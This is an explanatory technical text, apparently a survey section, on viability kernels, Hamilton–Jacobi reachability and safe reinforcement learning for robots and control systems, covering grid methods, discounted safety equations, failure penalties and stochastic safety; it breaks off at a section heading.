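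The proof of recursive feasibility doesn't cover this robot. When Derajić compared the network with a numerical solution for the same type of robot, about 1.6% of all the states tested were unsafe but classified as safe. The terminal set also changes whenever the robot detects something new. The old plan, extended by one action, ends in the old terminal set, but its final state may be outside the new set because of a newly visible obstacle. A proof would need a further condition linking each terminal set to the next.

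## How is the viability kernel computed or learned for large systems?

A program can approximate the viability kernel on a grid of states, with proven convergence, but the grid becomes too large when the state has more than about six variables. For larger systems, researchers train neural networks on samples of the system's behaviour. This scales much better, but the proofs depend on hard-to-check assumptions about the data and the networks' errors.

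### Grids

The recursion that removes states round by round needs a list of states and a sequence of steps, which a continuously moving system doesn't have. Frankowska and Quincampoix (1990), in *Viability Kernels of Differential Inclusions with Constraints*, pointed out that a continuous version often makes no progress if each round removes only the points on the edge of the remaining set from which every possible velocity leads out. In the one-number system, every velocity the controller can choose at x = 10 points outwards. Removing 10 leaves numbers arbitrarily close to it, so closing the set again puts 10 back. Frankowska and Quincampoix instead remove a small ball around each such point, with a radius that depends on how strongly the velocities point outwards. They proved that the sets then shrink to the kernel.

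In *Approximation of the viability kernel* (1994), Patrick Saint-Pierre replaced continuous motion with short time steps. For a suitable choice of steps, the kernels of the stepwise systems converge to the true kernel. The proof requires *Lipschitz* dynamics, meaning that the possible velocities change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the state.

A computer also needs a grid of states. An action usually leads from a grid point to a state between grid points, so a program that required exact matches would find almost no safe moves. Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre therefore enlarge each possible next state into a ball that contains at least one grid point. In each round, the program keeps a point if some action leads close enough to a point kept in the previous round. A bounded constraint set contains finitely many grid points, so the recursion stops after finitely many rounds.

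The enlargement can make the computed kernel much too large. The slow version of the one-number system (a = 1.01) has the kernel |x| ≤ 1, but on a grid with a spacing of 0.1 the program returns |x| ≤ 6. At x = 5, for example, the strongest push towards zero still lets the state rise to 5.04, but the nearest grid point is 5, so on the grid the state doesn't move. The same happens at every grid point up to 6. Reducing the limit to 1.1 requires a spacing of 0.002, which means 10,001 points for a single dimension. For the fast version (a = 2), a spacing of 0.1 gives exactly |x| ≤ 1, because the state moves further in each step.

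Shorter time steps therefore need a finer grid. For Lipschitz dynamics, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre's convergence theorem allows a grid spacing proportional to the square of the time step. Halving the time step then divides the spacing by four, which multiplies the number of grid points by 64 in three dimensions and by 4,096 in six.

The enlargement only adds possible moves, so every viable state has a kept grid point nearby, but some kept points may be unviable. A safety filter that relies on these points could therefore treat an unviable state as safe. Liniger and Lygeros avoid this for racing cars by computing a smaller kernel that allows for the grid's error.

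The main obstacle is the number of grid cells. With 100 points per dimension, a grid has a million cells in three dimensions and a trillion in six. At one byte per cell, the six-dimensional grid takes up a terabyte. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit at about six dimensions. A humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom has 74 dimensions, a position and a velocity for each degree of freedom, so its grid would have 10^148 cells.

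### A number instead of a yes or no

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* describes the kernel with a *value function*, which gives each state a number. The designer first chooses a *margin*, a function that is zero or positive in the constraint set and negative in the failure set. The value of a state is the best worst margin the controller can achieve from there:

V(x) = max over policies of the minimum over t ≥ 0 of margin(x(t)).

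For the braking car, the margin is the distance to the wall, which we replace with a painted line so that the distance can become negative. The best policy is to brake fully, and the distance is smallest when the car stops, so V = d − v²/(2b). At 30 m/s, a car 100 m from the line has a value of 10 and stops 10 m short of it, while a car 80 m away has a value of −10 and stops 10 m past it.

The viability kernel is the set of states where V(x) ≥ 0, because V(x) ≥ 0 exactly when some policy keeps the margin from ever becoming negative. This assumes that a best policy exists, which follows from the compactness and continuity conditions given earlier if the margin is also continuous.

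The worst margin on a path is either the present margin or the worst margin on the rest of the path, whichever is lower. The controller can't change the present margin, but it can choose the action that leads to the best remaining path. Therefore

V(x) = min{ margin(x), max over actions a of V(f(x, a)) }.

A program can solve this by starting with V₀ = margin and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. After k rounds, the states with V_k ≥ 0 are those in K_k, so this is the earlier set recursion with a number for each state instead of a yes or no. If there are disturbances, the program also takes the minimum over them after each action. In continuous time, the recursion becomes a Hamilton–Jacobi-type partial differential equation. Its standard solvers also use grids, so they have the same limit.

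The value function can jump at the kernel's edge. In the one-number system, let the margin be 10 − |x|, with a minimum of −1. The controller can keep the system at any state in the kernel, so the value at x = 1 is 9. From any state above 1, the system eventually passes 11, so the value is −1. A smooth approximation can't reproduce this drop of 10, which occurs where accuracy matters most.

### Why the recursion is hard to learn from samples

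*Temporal-difference learning*, a standard reinforcement learning method, uses one observed transition at a time instead of sweeping over a grid. It evaluates the right-hand side of the equation with its current guess for the next state, then moves its guess for the present state towards the result. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that convergence to a unique solution requires the update to be a *contraction*. A contraction multiplies the largest difference between any two guesses by at most some fixed factor below 1.

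The safety recursion isn't a contraction, and its equation can have many solutions. In the four-state example, the controller can stay at A or go to B, after which the system passes through C and D to failure. Give the four states a margin of 1 and failure a margin of −1. The true values are 1 for A and −1 for B, C and D. But the equation for A is

V(A) = min{1, max{V(A), −1}},

and every number from −1 to 1 satisfies it. If a learner guesses −0.5 for A, the update returns −0.5 and the mistake stays forever.

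A grid solver avoids this because it starts with A at its margin of 1, and no update lowers that value. A neural network may start at any value, and training it on other states can change its estimate for A.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, repaired this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Their *discounted safety Bellman equation* is

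V(x) = (1 − γ)·margin(x) + γ·min{ margin(x), max over a of V(f(x, a)) }.

The guess for the next state now has a weight of only γ, so each update multiplies the difference between two guesses by at most γ. For A the equation becomes V(A) = (1 − γ) + γ·V(A), whose only solution is 1. With γ = 0.9, a guess of −0.5 moves to −0.35 after one full update, and 22 updates cut the error to less than a tenth of its original size.

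The discount γ can be read as the probability that the episode continues after each step. If the episode ends, only the present margin counts. Solanki and colleagues object that the discount was added to the update without being derived from a score for the whole path.

### What the discount does to the boundary

Suppose a state has a margin of 1 and leads to failure, with margin −1, in n steps whatever the controller does. All the states on the way also have a margin of 1. Working back from the failure, each step multiplies the gap between the value and 1 by γ. The gap is 2 at the failure, so the value n steps earlier is

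V = 1 − 2γⁿ.

This is negative only if γⁿ is greater than ½. If the failure is further away, the unviable state has a positive value and looks safe. The discount has replaced the infinite horizon with a finite one:

| Discount factor | Longest delay with a negative value | Updates needed to cut an error to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 steps | 22 |
| 0.99 | 68 steps | 230 |
| 0.999 | 692 steps | 2,302 |

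Raising γ towards 1 moves the boundary towards the kernel but slows learning. Many researchers therefore start with a low γ and raise it during training.

This horizon also depends on the scale of the margin, even when the constraint and the kernel stay the same. With a discount factor of 0.99, the horizon is 10 steps if the states before failure have a margin of 9 instead of 1. It is 229 steps if those states have a margin of 1 and failure has a margin of −9.

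The exact solution of the discounted equation accepts every viable state, but also some unviable ones. The equation replaces part of min{margin, next value} with the margin, which is never smaller than that minimum, so the discounted value is never below the true one.

In the one-number system with the margin cut off at −1 and γ = 0.99, the boundary of the fast version moves only from 1 to about 1.004, but the boundary of the slow version moves to almost 7. At 6.8, the slow version has a positive discounted value, although it will break its constraint within 45 steps.

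A different margin, 0 throughout the constraint set and −1 at failure, keeps the sign of the value correct. A state n steps from unavoidable failure then has the value −γⁿ, which is negative for every n, while viable states have the value 0. Solanki and colleagues use a related running cost, which is zero outside the failure set and negative inside it, and prove that the sign of the value stays correct over a finite horizon. They contrast this with the earlier method in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018). That method also gives a contraction, but its safe set can be too large or too small at a fixed discount.

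A value with the correct sign is of little use if it is too close to zero to detect. In the slow one-number system, the best policy from 1.001 fails at step 916, and with γ = 0.99 the value of that state is about −0.0001. A network that overestimates the value by slightly more than 0.0001 will classify the state as viable.

### Learning from longer stretches of data

One-step updates also pass information back slowly. If a robot falls 50 steps after a push, information about the fall has to pass back through 50 states, one update at a time. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead takes a random-length stretch of recorded steps and uses the worst margin observed on it. It also includes the network's current estimate for the last state in the stretch, with a probability that falls as the stretch gets longer. Because this probability is below 1, the update is a contraction even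 though the observed margins aren't discounted.

They tested the method on a simulated humanoid robot, after training a separate policy to walk. The network had to predict whether that policy would lead to a fall or collision. The table gives the share of states with an unsafe future that each version classified as safe:

| Training method | Balance, flat ground | Balance, rough ground | Balance and obstacles |
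|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, discounted | 49.3% | 59.7% | 60.5% |
| Stretches averaging 2 steps | 31.9% | 45.5% | 48.0% |
| Stretches averaging 20 steps | 0.4% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| Stretches averaging 100 steps | 0.2% | 6.5% | 6.1% |

The averages are nominal because the recordings are finite. When Chen and colleagues cut their method to one step, it did about as badly as the discounted method, so the slow passage of information was probably the main problem. Capping the stretches at 50 steps barely changed the results on flat ground and with obstacles, so the failures in these tests probably came soon after the disturbances. The results therefore provide little evidence about much longer delays.

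On a real robot, the long stretches reduced the share of missed failures from 45% to 20% for balance and from 72% to 31% for obstacles. For balance, stretches averaging two steps did slightly better, perhaps because the robot's noisy sensors made its motion harder to predict.

Chen and colleagues prove that their solution converges to the undiscounted value as the stretches get longer, but only for trajectories of unlimited length. For any fixed setting, the exact solution can understate the danger but never overstate it, so it may accept unsafe states, as the discounted equation can. It also covers only the policy that generated the data, and the states from which that policy stays safe may be a small part of the kernel.

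### Learning the sets as yes-or-no labels

Wang and Zhang avoid values that fade with distance by training networks on the sets K₁, K₂, K₃ and so on. Their method, Monotone Viability Learning, works from a fixed collection of recorded transitions and needs no model of the dynamics. In each round it does the following:

1. It labels a transition 1 if it involved no violation and ended in a state that the previous round kept, and 0 otherwise.
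2. It trains a network to estimate the probability of a 1 from each state.
3. It removes the states where this probability is below a threshold, which Wang and Zhang set at 0.1.

The labels stay 0 or 1 in every round, so a failure 500 steps away produces the same label as one 5 steps away. The threshold is low because a state is viable if a single action works, even if most of the recorded actions from it don't. To avoid removing recorded states wrongly, the method keeps a state in the set through round k if the recording shows k safe steps in a row from it, whatever the network predicts.

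Wang and Zhang tested the accuracy of the sets on a *Dubins car*, which moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car had to avoid a round obstacle. They trained on 200,000 transitions and compared the result with a grid solution of 331,240 cells. One competitor, FISOR, learns from the same data with discounted updates. The other, from *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026), combines a contraction with a value whose sign is correct, but uses the known dynamics. Overlap in the table means the states that both the method and the grid solution call viable, as a share of those that either does:

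| | Overlap with grid solution | Unviable states accepted | Viable states rejected | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone Viability Learning | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| Reachability-preserving operator | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |

Monotone Viability Learning had the best overlap but also accepted the most unviable states. The difference from the reachability-preserving operator is within the variation between its three training runs. FISOR's caution probably comes from how the method learns from the data. Discounting alone can't explain it, because the exact solution of the discounted equation never rejects a viable state.

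This car is an easy test of long horizons because every unavoidable collision happens within about one unit of time, or ten control steps. The car moves at speed 1 with a minimum turning radius of 1, and the obstacle has a radius of 0.8. If the car drives straight at the centre, it can still avoid the obstacle by turning 0.7 from its edge. From just inside that distance, it hits the obstacle after about one unit of time even if it steers as hard as it can. The ten-step limit fits Wang and Zhang's finding that accuracy levelled off at about round 10.

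They then tested the method on 17 benchmark tasks. Eight involve simulated balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots that run along a corridor or around a circle, and nine involve driving on different roads in different traffic. One policy imitated the best recorded behaviour, and a network trained on the final sets checked each of its actions. If an action failed, the system chose whichever of ten candidates, including the original, had the lowest predicted cost.

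The method met the cost limit on every task and had the lowest average cost of the seven methods tested. Some of the other methods earned higher average rewards, but their average costs exceeded the limit. The limit is looser than viability, because it allows an average cost of 10 per episode, while a system that stays in the kernel has a cost of zero. The method's average cost was about 0.4 on the first eight tasks and 0.3 on the driving tasks. One possible reason it wasn't zero is that the replacement action doesn't have to pass the safety check.

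### What the guarantee assumes about the data

Wang and Zhang prove that the learned set contains no unviable states if the transitions are deterministic and, in every round, the network's estimate is close to the true probability at every state still in the set. If the network never overestimates by as much as the threshold, no unviable state remains after the recursion. With a threshold of 0.1, this condition fails if the network returns 0.12 at even one state where the true probability is 0.

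The proof shows that the method also keeps a group of viable states only if, from each state in the group, the system stays in the group under the recorded actions with a probability of at least the threshold plus the network's largest underestimate.

This is a strong requirement near the kernel's edge, where few actions are safe. In the one-number system with a = 2, only a full push keeps the system in the kernel from x = 1. If the recorded pushes are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the chance of a full push is zero. Even with perfect networks, the recursion then shrinks the set to |x| ≤ 0.8, apart from any recorded states it protects. If full pushes at −1 and at 1 each make up a quarter of the recorded pushes, the recursion keeps the whole kernel. Wang and Zhang's car data included steering at its limits, so it covered the actions that matter at the edge. Records of cautious human drivers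 might contain hardly any of these actions.

### One value for reward and safety

The methods so far estimate safety separately from the task. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two in a single value for each action. Leaving out disturbances and random transitions, their equation is

Q(x, a) = (1 − γ)·min{reward, margin(x)} + γ·min{reward + best Q at the next state, S(x, a)},

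where S(x, a) is the discounted safety value of taking action a and then following the current policy. Future reward can't raise Q above the limit set by S. If an action leads to failure, S is negative, and so is Q if the margin has a large enough scale. The agent then prefers any safe action, however much reward the unsafe one offers.

S depends on the policy, which depends on Q. A tiny change in Q can switch the best action and change S abruptly, so the two updates together may not be a contraction. Rao and colleagues therefore update S faster than Q, which lets the safety estimate keep up with the policy.

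They prove that the method converges to the best reward a safe policy can achieve, but only for a finite table of states and actions, with unbiased estimates and learning rates that shrink at suitable speeds. The values must also end up close to a table that ranks safe actions above unsafe ones. The theorem shows that learning then completes the correction and never undoes it, but not that learning gets that close from an arbitrary start.

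The designer also has to multiply the margin by a factor large enough that it never limits the reward of a safe policy. If γ is 0.99, the highest reward is 1 and a safe policy's smallest safety value anywhere in the kernel is 0.1, the proof requires a factor of 1,010. Rao and colleagues warn that such large factors can make learning numerically unstable, and in practice they tune the factor by hand.

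The proof also assumes that S is clearly negative for every action that leaves the kernel. By the calculation above, this assumption is false when the failure is too far away. With margins of 1 and −1 and γ = 0.99, S can be positive for an action that leads to certain failure 100 steps later. Multiplying the margin by a positive constant doesn't change the sign of S.

The experiments used neural networks in 11 simulated walking, running and balancing tasks, with a learned opponent that disturbed the robot. Across 1,500 test runs per task, the method's average cost rounded to 0.00 in seven tasks and was at most 0.03 in the others. Its reward was higher than a conventional safety filter's in ten tasks. For a hopping robot, the reward was 3,267 against the filter's 1,170, but the cost was also higher, at 0.03 against 0.00. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the strict guarantee no longer holds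 with neural networks.

### Which errors are dangerous

Accepting an unviable state is the more dangerous mistake for a safety filter, because the filter can then let the system move to a state from which nothing can prevent failure.

An error rate of 0.4% over randomly chosen states could be much higher over the states a controller visits. Errors tend to cluster at the kernel's edge, and a controller that seeks reward may spend much of its time there, because the fastest path around a track or past an obstacle often runs along that edge.

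How long a mistake lasts depends on whether it wrongly keeps or wrongly removes a state. In the four-state example, suppose the first round wrongly keeps D. If the next round makes no mistake, it removes D, and later rounds remove C and B, so the error adds only one round. But if the network makes the same mistake every round, D stays and makes C and B look safe as well.

Suppose instead that the first round wrongly removes A. A is viable only because the controller can stay there, and staying at A no longer leads to a state in the set. Later rounds can't restore A, and the calculation ends with an empty set. This kind of error doesn't itself lead the system into danger, but it can leave a filter with no approved action, and whatever the filter then does has no safety guarantee. To prevent such errors, Wang and Zhang protect states that have recorded safe continuations from removal. When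 they dropped this protection in the eight non-driving tasks, the average reward fell and the average cost rose.

The undiscounted value recursion has the same weakness, since a value that is too low can still satisfy it, as the guess of −0.5 for A does. The discounted equation corrects such errors, but it also classifies states as safe when their failure is far enough away.

The form of the network can rule out some errors. The value of a state never exceeds its margin, so Derajić has the network learn only a correction that is zero or positive, which the program subtracts from the margin. However badly the network performs, the predicted safe set never includes a state inside a known obstacle, but it can still include a state from which a collision is unavoidable.

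Derajić also replaced the grid that supplies the training examples with a search over sequences of extreme actions. This works when the action affects the velocity linearly and the limits on the actions form a shape with flat sides, because a best action then lies at a corner of that shape. The method handled systems with up to 13 state variables. With 13 variables, a grid with 100 points per dimension would need 10^26 cells. Derajić calls the results barrier "candidates". Training enforces the barrier condition only at sampled states, so a guarantee would still need a separate proof that the condition holds between those states.

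## Can a penalty for failure teach a system to stay in the viability kernel?

A large enough penalty for failure makes the best policy stay in the viability kernel if every unavoidable failure happens within some fixed number of steps. The penalty needed grows exponentially with that number. If unavoidable failures can take arbitrarily long, there may be no finite penalty that works. Even when there is one, a learning algorithm may not find the best policy.

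### How delay weakens a penalty

A reinforcement learning agent usually maximises its *return*, a sum of rewards in which each further step into the future multiplies the weight by the discount factor γ. The simplest way to add safety is to subtract a penalty p at failure:

return = r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + … − γⁿ·p,

where n is the step at which the system fails. A policy that never fails pays no penalty.

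With γ = 0.99, a failure 500 steps away has a weight of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066. Suppose a *fatal action*, one that takes the system out of the kernel, earns one extra unit of reward now and makes the system fail 500 steps later. If nothing else differs, the penalty has to exceed 152 units to make the action a bad choice. If the action earns an extra unit at every step until the failure, the penalty has to exceed about 15,100:

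| Steps until failure | Weight of the penalty | Penalty needed, one extra unit | Penalty needed, one extra unit per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 152 | 15,100 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 23,200 | 2.3 million |

The last column agrees with a general bound by Thomas and colleagues. They charge a penalty C at every step after a failure instead of once. If the dynamics are deterministic, rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and every unviable state leads to failure within H steps, it is enough that

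C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

The proof compares the best case for leaving the kernel with the worst case for staying in it. An agent that leaves earns at most r_max per step for H steps, then loses C at every step forever. An agent that stays can earn at least r_min per step forever. The bound makes the first total smaller than the second. For rewards between 0 and 1, adding up the discounted penalties gives the figures in the last column.

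Thomas and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots, with γ = 0.99 and H = 10. The algorithm trained in a learned model of the robot and recalculated the penalty from the rewards observed so far. Its rewards were similar to or higher than those of methods without such a model, with a fraction of their safety violations. When the researchers set the penalty by hand, a larger penalty reduced violations during training but made the algorithm learn the task more slowly. They chose H without knowing the longest possible delay, so the bound didn't guarantee safety in these tests.

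### When a finite penalty is enough

Massiani and colleagues call a value function *safe* if every policy that is optimal for it keeps the system in the kernel and achieves the highest return possible for a policy that does so. They prove that every penalty above some threshold p* produces a safe value function. Raising the penalty further doesn't change the values in the kernel, because an optimal policy never incurs it there.

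The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics, bounded rewards and the existence of an optimal policy. It also assumes that from any unviable state the system fails within some number of steps T, whatever the controller does. The proof then has three steps:

1. From an unviable state, the system pays at least γ^T·p. The rewards it can collect before failing are limited, so a large enough p makes the values of all unviable states as low as we like.
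2. From a viable state, some policy never pays the penalty. The value of a viable state therefore has a floor that doesn't depend on p.
3. For a large enough p, every unviable state is worth so much less than every viable one that no immediate reward can make up the difference. Take any policy that leaves the kernel, and replace it with a safe policy just before it does so. The return rises, so the original policy wasn't optimal.

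The first step fails without a common bound T, because the weight γ^T could be arbitrarily close to zero. p* grows exponentially in T because its formula contains the factor 1/γ^T.

### A system without a longest delay

The one-number system violates the assumption because the best exit time has no upper limit near the kernel's edge. Whether a finite penalty still works depends on the reward.

In the slow version (a = 1.01), the kernel is |x| ≤ 1. If the agent earns 1 at every step with x above 1 and nothing otherwise, it can stay at x = 1 forever and earn nothing, or move to 1.001 and then push back as hard as possible, which earns 916 rewards before the system fails. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for failure must be about 1 million or more to make leaving the worse choice. Moving to 1.0001 instead delays the failure further and raises the required penalty to about 10 million. For any finite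 penalty, the agent can gain by leaving the kernel in a small enough step.

In the fast version (a = 2), such steps soon become too small to matter. The smallest number above 1 that a computer can store in the usual 64-bit format is about 1 + 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. A system that starts there fails after 56 steps, so a penalty of 76 is enough.

The agent in this example gains from tiny steps because its reward jumps at the edge of the kernel. Suppose instead that the reward is x − 1, which rises gradually from zero at the edge, so that a smaller step earns less. In the fast version, the gain shrinks faster than the weight of the penalty, and a penalty of 19 deters every departure from x = 1. A bound on the delay is therefore sufficient but not necessary. In the slow version, the gain shrinks slightly more slowly than the penalty's weight. The penalty needed is about 8,700 for a step to 1.001 and 11,000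 for a step to 1.0001, and it grows without limit as the step shrinks.

Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that their condition on the values rules out continuous-time systems with Lipschitz dynamics, which include most smooth models in control engineering. They leave open the problem of finding a different condition that would extend the theorem to these systems.

### A robot on a shelf and a satellite

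The paper's first example is the robot that can drive off a shelf. With time in seconds, the robot takes 5 s to drive from the edge to the far end and 1 s to fall from the edge. The reward is deliberately badly designed. The robot loses 1 per second on the shelf until it reaches the far end, and gains 1 per second while it falls.

In continuous time, a reward t seconds away is weighted by e^(−t/τ), where a larger τ means a more far-sighted agent. With τ = 1 s, the threshold penalty in this example is 4.4. If the fall takes 5 s instead of 1 s, the threshold rises to 295. A short-sighted agent with τ = 0.2 s needs a penalty of 59 even for the 1 s fall.

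As the agent becomes more far-sighted, the threshold falls to about 4.2 near τ = 1.5 s and then rises slowly towards 6. It rises because the agent gives more weight to the reward it loses by driving across the shelf. *ROSARL* (2023), which looks for the smallest penalty that produces safe policies, describes a similar problem. If ordinary steps have negative rewards, the penalty must also be large enough that the agent doesn't fail on purpose to avoid them.

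The second example is a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. Massiani and colleagues computed its values on a grid with γ = 0.6 and tried several rewards:

| Reward | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | Any above 0 |
| 1 at the target orbit, at rest | Any above 0 |
| 1 near the target height, at any speed | 111 |
| −1 at high speed, plus a cost for using the thruster | 136 |

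The first two rewards never make an unviable state attractive. The third also rewards the satellite for passing the target height when it is moving too fast to avoid failure. The fourth makes some viable states unattractive. Although the rewards look reasonable, the last two penalties are roughly a hundred times their size.

A safe value function of this kind can also be used to identify the kernel, because some threshold separates the values of viable and unviable states. With a reward of 1 at the target and a penalty of 1, any threshold between −0.0054 and 0 works. For the fourth reward, the threshold has to lie between −4.54 and −4.53, a gap so narrow that an approximate value function could easily miss it.

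The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, which can change the value of a viable state while learning about an unviable one. Very large penalties can also hinder exploration and make the calculations unstable. Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, even though the theorem allows any larger one.

### Making the penalty arrive sooner

A longer delay before the penalty means the penalty must be larger, so designers can try to apply it earlier. If the run ended when the robot crossed the edge of the shelf, a penalty of 1 at that point would be enough. But the designer would have to know that crossing the edge is fatal, and in most systems the designer doesn't know where the kernel ends.

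Another solution is *eventual discounting*, used in *RECREG* (2026), which applies the discount factor only at unsafe states. The first violation then has its full weight whether it comes after 5 steps or 5,000. The paper proves that a policy that minimises the resulting penalty is as safe as any policy can be. However, updates on safe steps no longer shrink errors, so learning loses the contraction property that discounting at every step provides.

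### Limits on average cost

Much research on safe reinforcement learning uses *constrained Markov decision processes*. The designer defines a cost, such as 1 for each failure, and looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most some limit d.

A positive limit permits some failures. If the limit d is 0.01 and each run can fail only once, up to one run in a hundred may fail. Discounting the cost makes the limit much looser. When γ = 0.99, a policy that fails at step 500 in every run has an expected discounted cost of 0.0066, so it satisfies the limit.

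A limit of zero on the average cost, however, rules out any positive probability of failure, because costs are never negative. This holds even with discounting, since a failure at any finite step still has a positive weight. Massiani and colleagues show that the problem then becomes an ordinary unconstrained one in which the only available actions are those that keep the system in the kernel.

They also show that a fixed penalty can't replace a positive limit on the probability of failure. In their example, the system can stay where it is and earn nothing, or take a fatal action that earns a reward. The limit allows the fatal action with a probability of up to 10%. The best policy always takes the fatal action if the penalty is below 10, and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability gives the same return, so the system has no reason to choose 10%.

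Many algorithms for constrained problems adjust the penalty during training until the average cost meets the limit. Rao and colleagues also tested three constrained methods, with the limit set to zero, on the 11 tasks described earlier, where their own method's average cost never exceeded 0.03. PPO-Lag, which adjusts a penalty this way, averaged a cost of at least 0.25 in every task. Its worst average was 153, almost all of it apparently from one of five training runs. SAC-Lag, which also adjusts a penalty, reached zero in two tasks. An exact solution with a limit of zero would never fail, so these costs reflect the difficulty of learning and don't show that the criterion is too weak.

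### Counting the actions that remain

An agent learns about the kernel from a penalty only when it fails. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) proposes a number that also distinguishes between viable states. The *safety measure* of a state is the number of available actions that keep the system in the kernel or, if actions vary continuously, the length, area or volume of the set of such actions.

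In the fast one-number system, the permitted actions at x = 0.5 run from −1 to 0, so the measure is 1. In general, the measure is 2 − 2|x|, which falls from 2 at the centre of the kernel to 0 at the edge. At exactly x = 1 the measure is 0 even though the state is viable, because only one action is permitted and a single point has no length.

Heim and colleagues learn the measure without a model of the dynamics. After each action, the learner records 0 if the system failed, and otherwise its current estimate of the measure at the next state. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, generalises from these records to untried states and actions. If every action from a state has an estimated measure of 0, the state's estimated measure becomes 0 too, and actions that lead to it are then also recorded as 0, without discounting. Heim and colleagues prove that,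 for finite systems with endless random sampling, the estimates for all fatal actions converge to 0.

Heim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated spaceship that has to hover against gravity and on a simple model of a running robot. After 250 samples for the spaceship and 500 for the runner, the learned sets were close to the true ones. About 8% of the samples were failures, so they recommend the method for systems in which failures are costly but not critical. Both examples had one state variable and one action variable, and extending the method to larger systems remains difficult.

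A learner may not need the whole kernel. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* considers a filter that corrects a given policy as little as possible. The filter has to include the best permitted correction and exclude any fatal action that is at least as close to the policy's proposal. Errors about other actions don't affect the result. In a test on a similar spaceship, the learner failed 4 times in 196 samples. Its estimate left out 43% of the viable combinations of state and action, but its corrections differed from the ideal ones by an average of only 2% of the action range.

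The safety measure can also be misleading. Suppose a state has ten viable actions, each leading to a state with only one. The first state has a measure of 10, but the controller will have almost no room for error after the next step. Heim and colleagues write that once the measure is above a chosen level, a controller can keep it there indefinitely, but this example shows that this isn't always possible.

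### Entropy as a count of future options

*Viability of Future Actions* makes a similar objection and proposes using *entropy* instead. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. It is zero if the policy always picks the same action, and ln k if it picks evenly among k actions. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already add an entropy bonus to the reward to encourage exploration. A *temperature* α sets the size of the bonus.

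A safe policy can choose only among viable actions, so its entropy in a state with k viable actions is at most ln k. An agent that maximises entropy over time therefore tends to avoid states with few viable actions. Entropy depends on what the policy does, unlike the count in Heim and colleagues' measure. The policy gets a bonus for an action only if it sometimes takes that action and is left with the options that follow.

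The bonus weakens the theorem about penalties, because the optimal policy gives every action some probability, including fatal ones. If a state has one safe action and one fatal action worth 10 units less, the policy takes the fatal one about 0.005% of the time at α = 1 and 7.6% at α = 4. No finite penalty reduces this probability to zero, but in systems with finitely many states, a large enough penalty makes the probability of each fatal action as small as we like. It also makes the policy that always picks the most likely action completely safe. If the penalty comes only at failure, the size needed still grows exponentially with the length of the longest path through unviable states.

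The experiments tested whether policies trained with a higher temperature also cope better with disturbances. One task was to lean a pendulum towards an angle at which its motor is too weak to hold it, and the other was to make a one-legged robot hop. Training had no added noise. For testing, the researchers used each policy's most likely action and added random noise of up to half the largest possible action. The table shows the share of test runs without a failure, averaged over 25 training runs:

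| Temperature | Pendulum | Hopping robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 83% |

The pendulum became safer by staying more upright, which earned less reward. The hopping robot moved more slowly at higher temperatures, and in some training runs it learned to stand still. Its results varied widely between training runs. Even without noise, the robot stayed safe in only 93% of test runs at a temperature of 0.1 and 89% at 1.0, so training a neural network with the penalty didn't achieve the safety that the theorem guarantees for exact solutions. The link between entropy and resistance to noise is an experimental finding, and there is no proof of how much noise a policy trained at a given temperature can withstand.

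## What can safety for all time mean when there is random noise?

Random noise can make safety for all time impossible. If the probability of failure at every step is at least some fixed positive number, the system will eventually fail under every policy, and a viability kernel that requires safety with probability 1 is empty. Safety for all time is still possible if the noise is bounded and the controller can withstand it, or if the risk per step shrinks fast enough. Otherwise, designers need a weaker guarantee, such as a high probability of safety over a fixed period.

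### Small risks that never stop

Suppose that at each step the system fails with probability at least ε, whatever has happened before and whatever the controller does. It then survives n steps with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. This is the main objection to infinite-horizon criteria. The table shows the best possible chance of survival:

| Risk per step (ε) | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
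|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 90% | 37% | Practically 0% |
| 0.000001 | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |
| 0.00000001 | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99% |

At ten steps per second, a million steps take about 28 hours. For a robot to have a 99% chance of lasting that long, its risk of failure at each step can be no more than about one in a hundred million.

Gao, Johansson and Xie (2019), in *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets*, studied a room whose temperature must stay between 23 and 28 °C. Each minute, the controller can heat or cool the room by up to 2 °C. The room also loses a tenth of the difference between its temperature and that of the 15 °C outside air, and a normally distributed disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C shifts its temperature. From any permitted temperature, the best policy keeps the room in range for 50 minutes with more than 98% probability.

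The same room is certain to leave the range eventually. The controller's safest choice in any minute is to aim for the middle, 25.5 °C, but even then the disturbance exceeds 2.5 °C about once in 1.7 million minutes. The chance of staying in range is therefore at most 74% for a year and at most 5% for ten years.

### Noise with a limit

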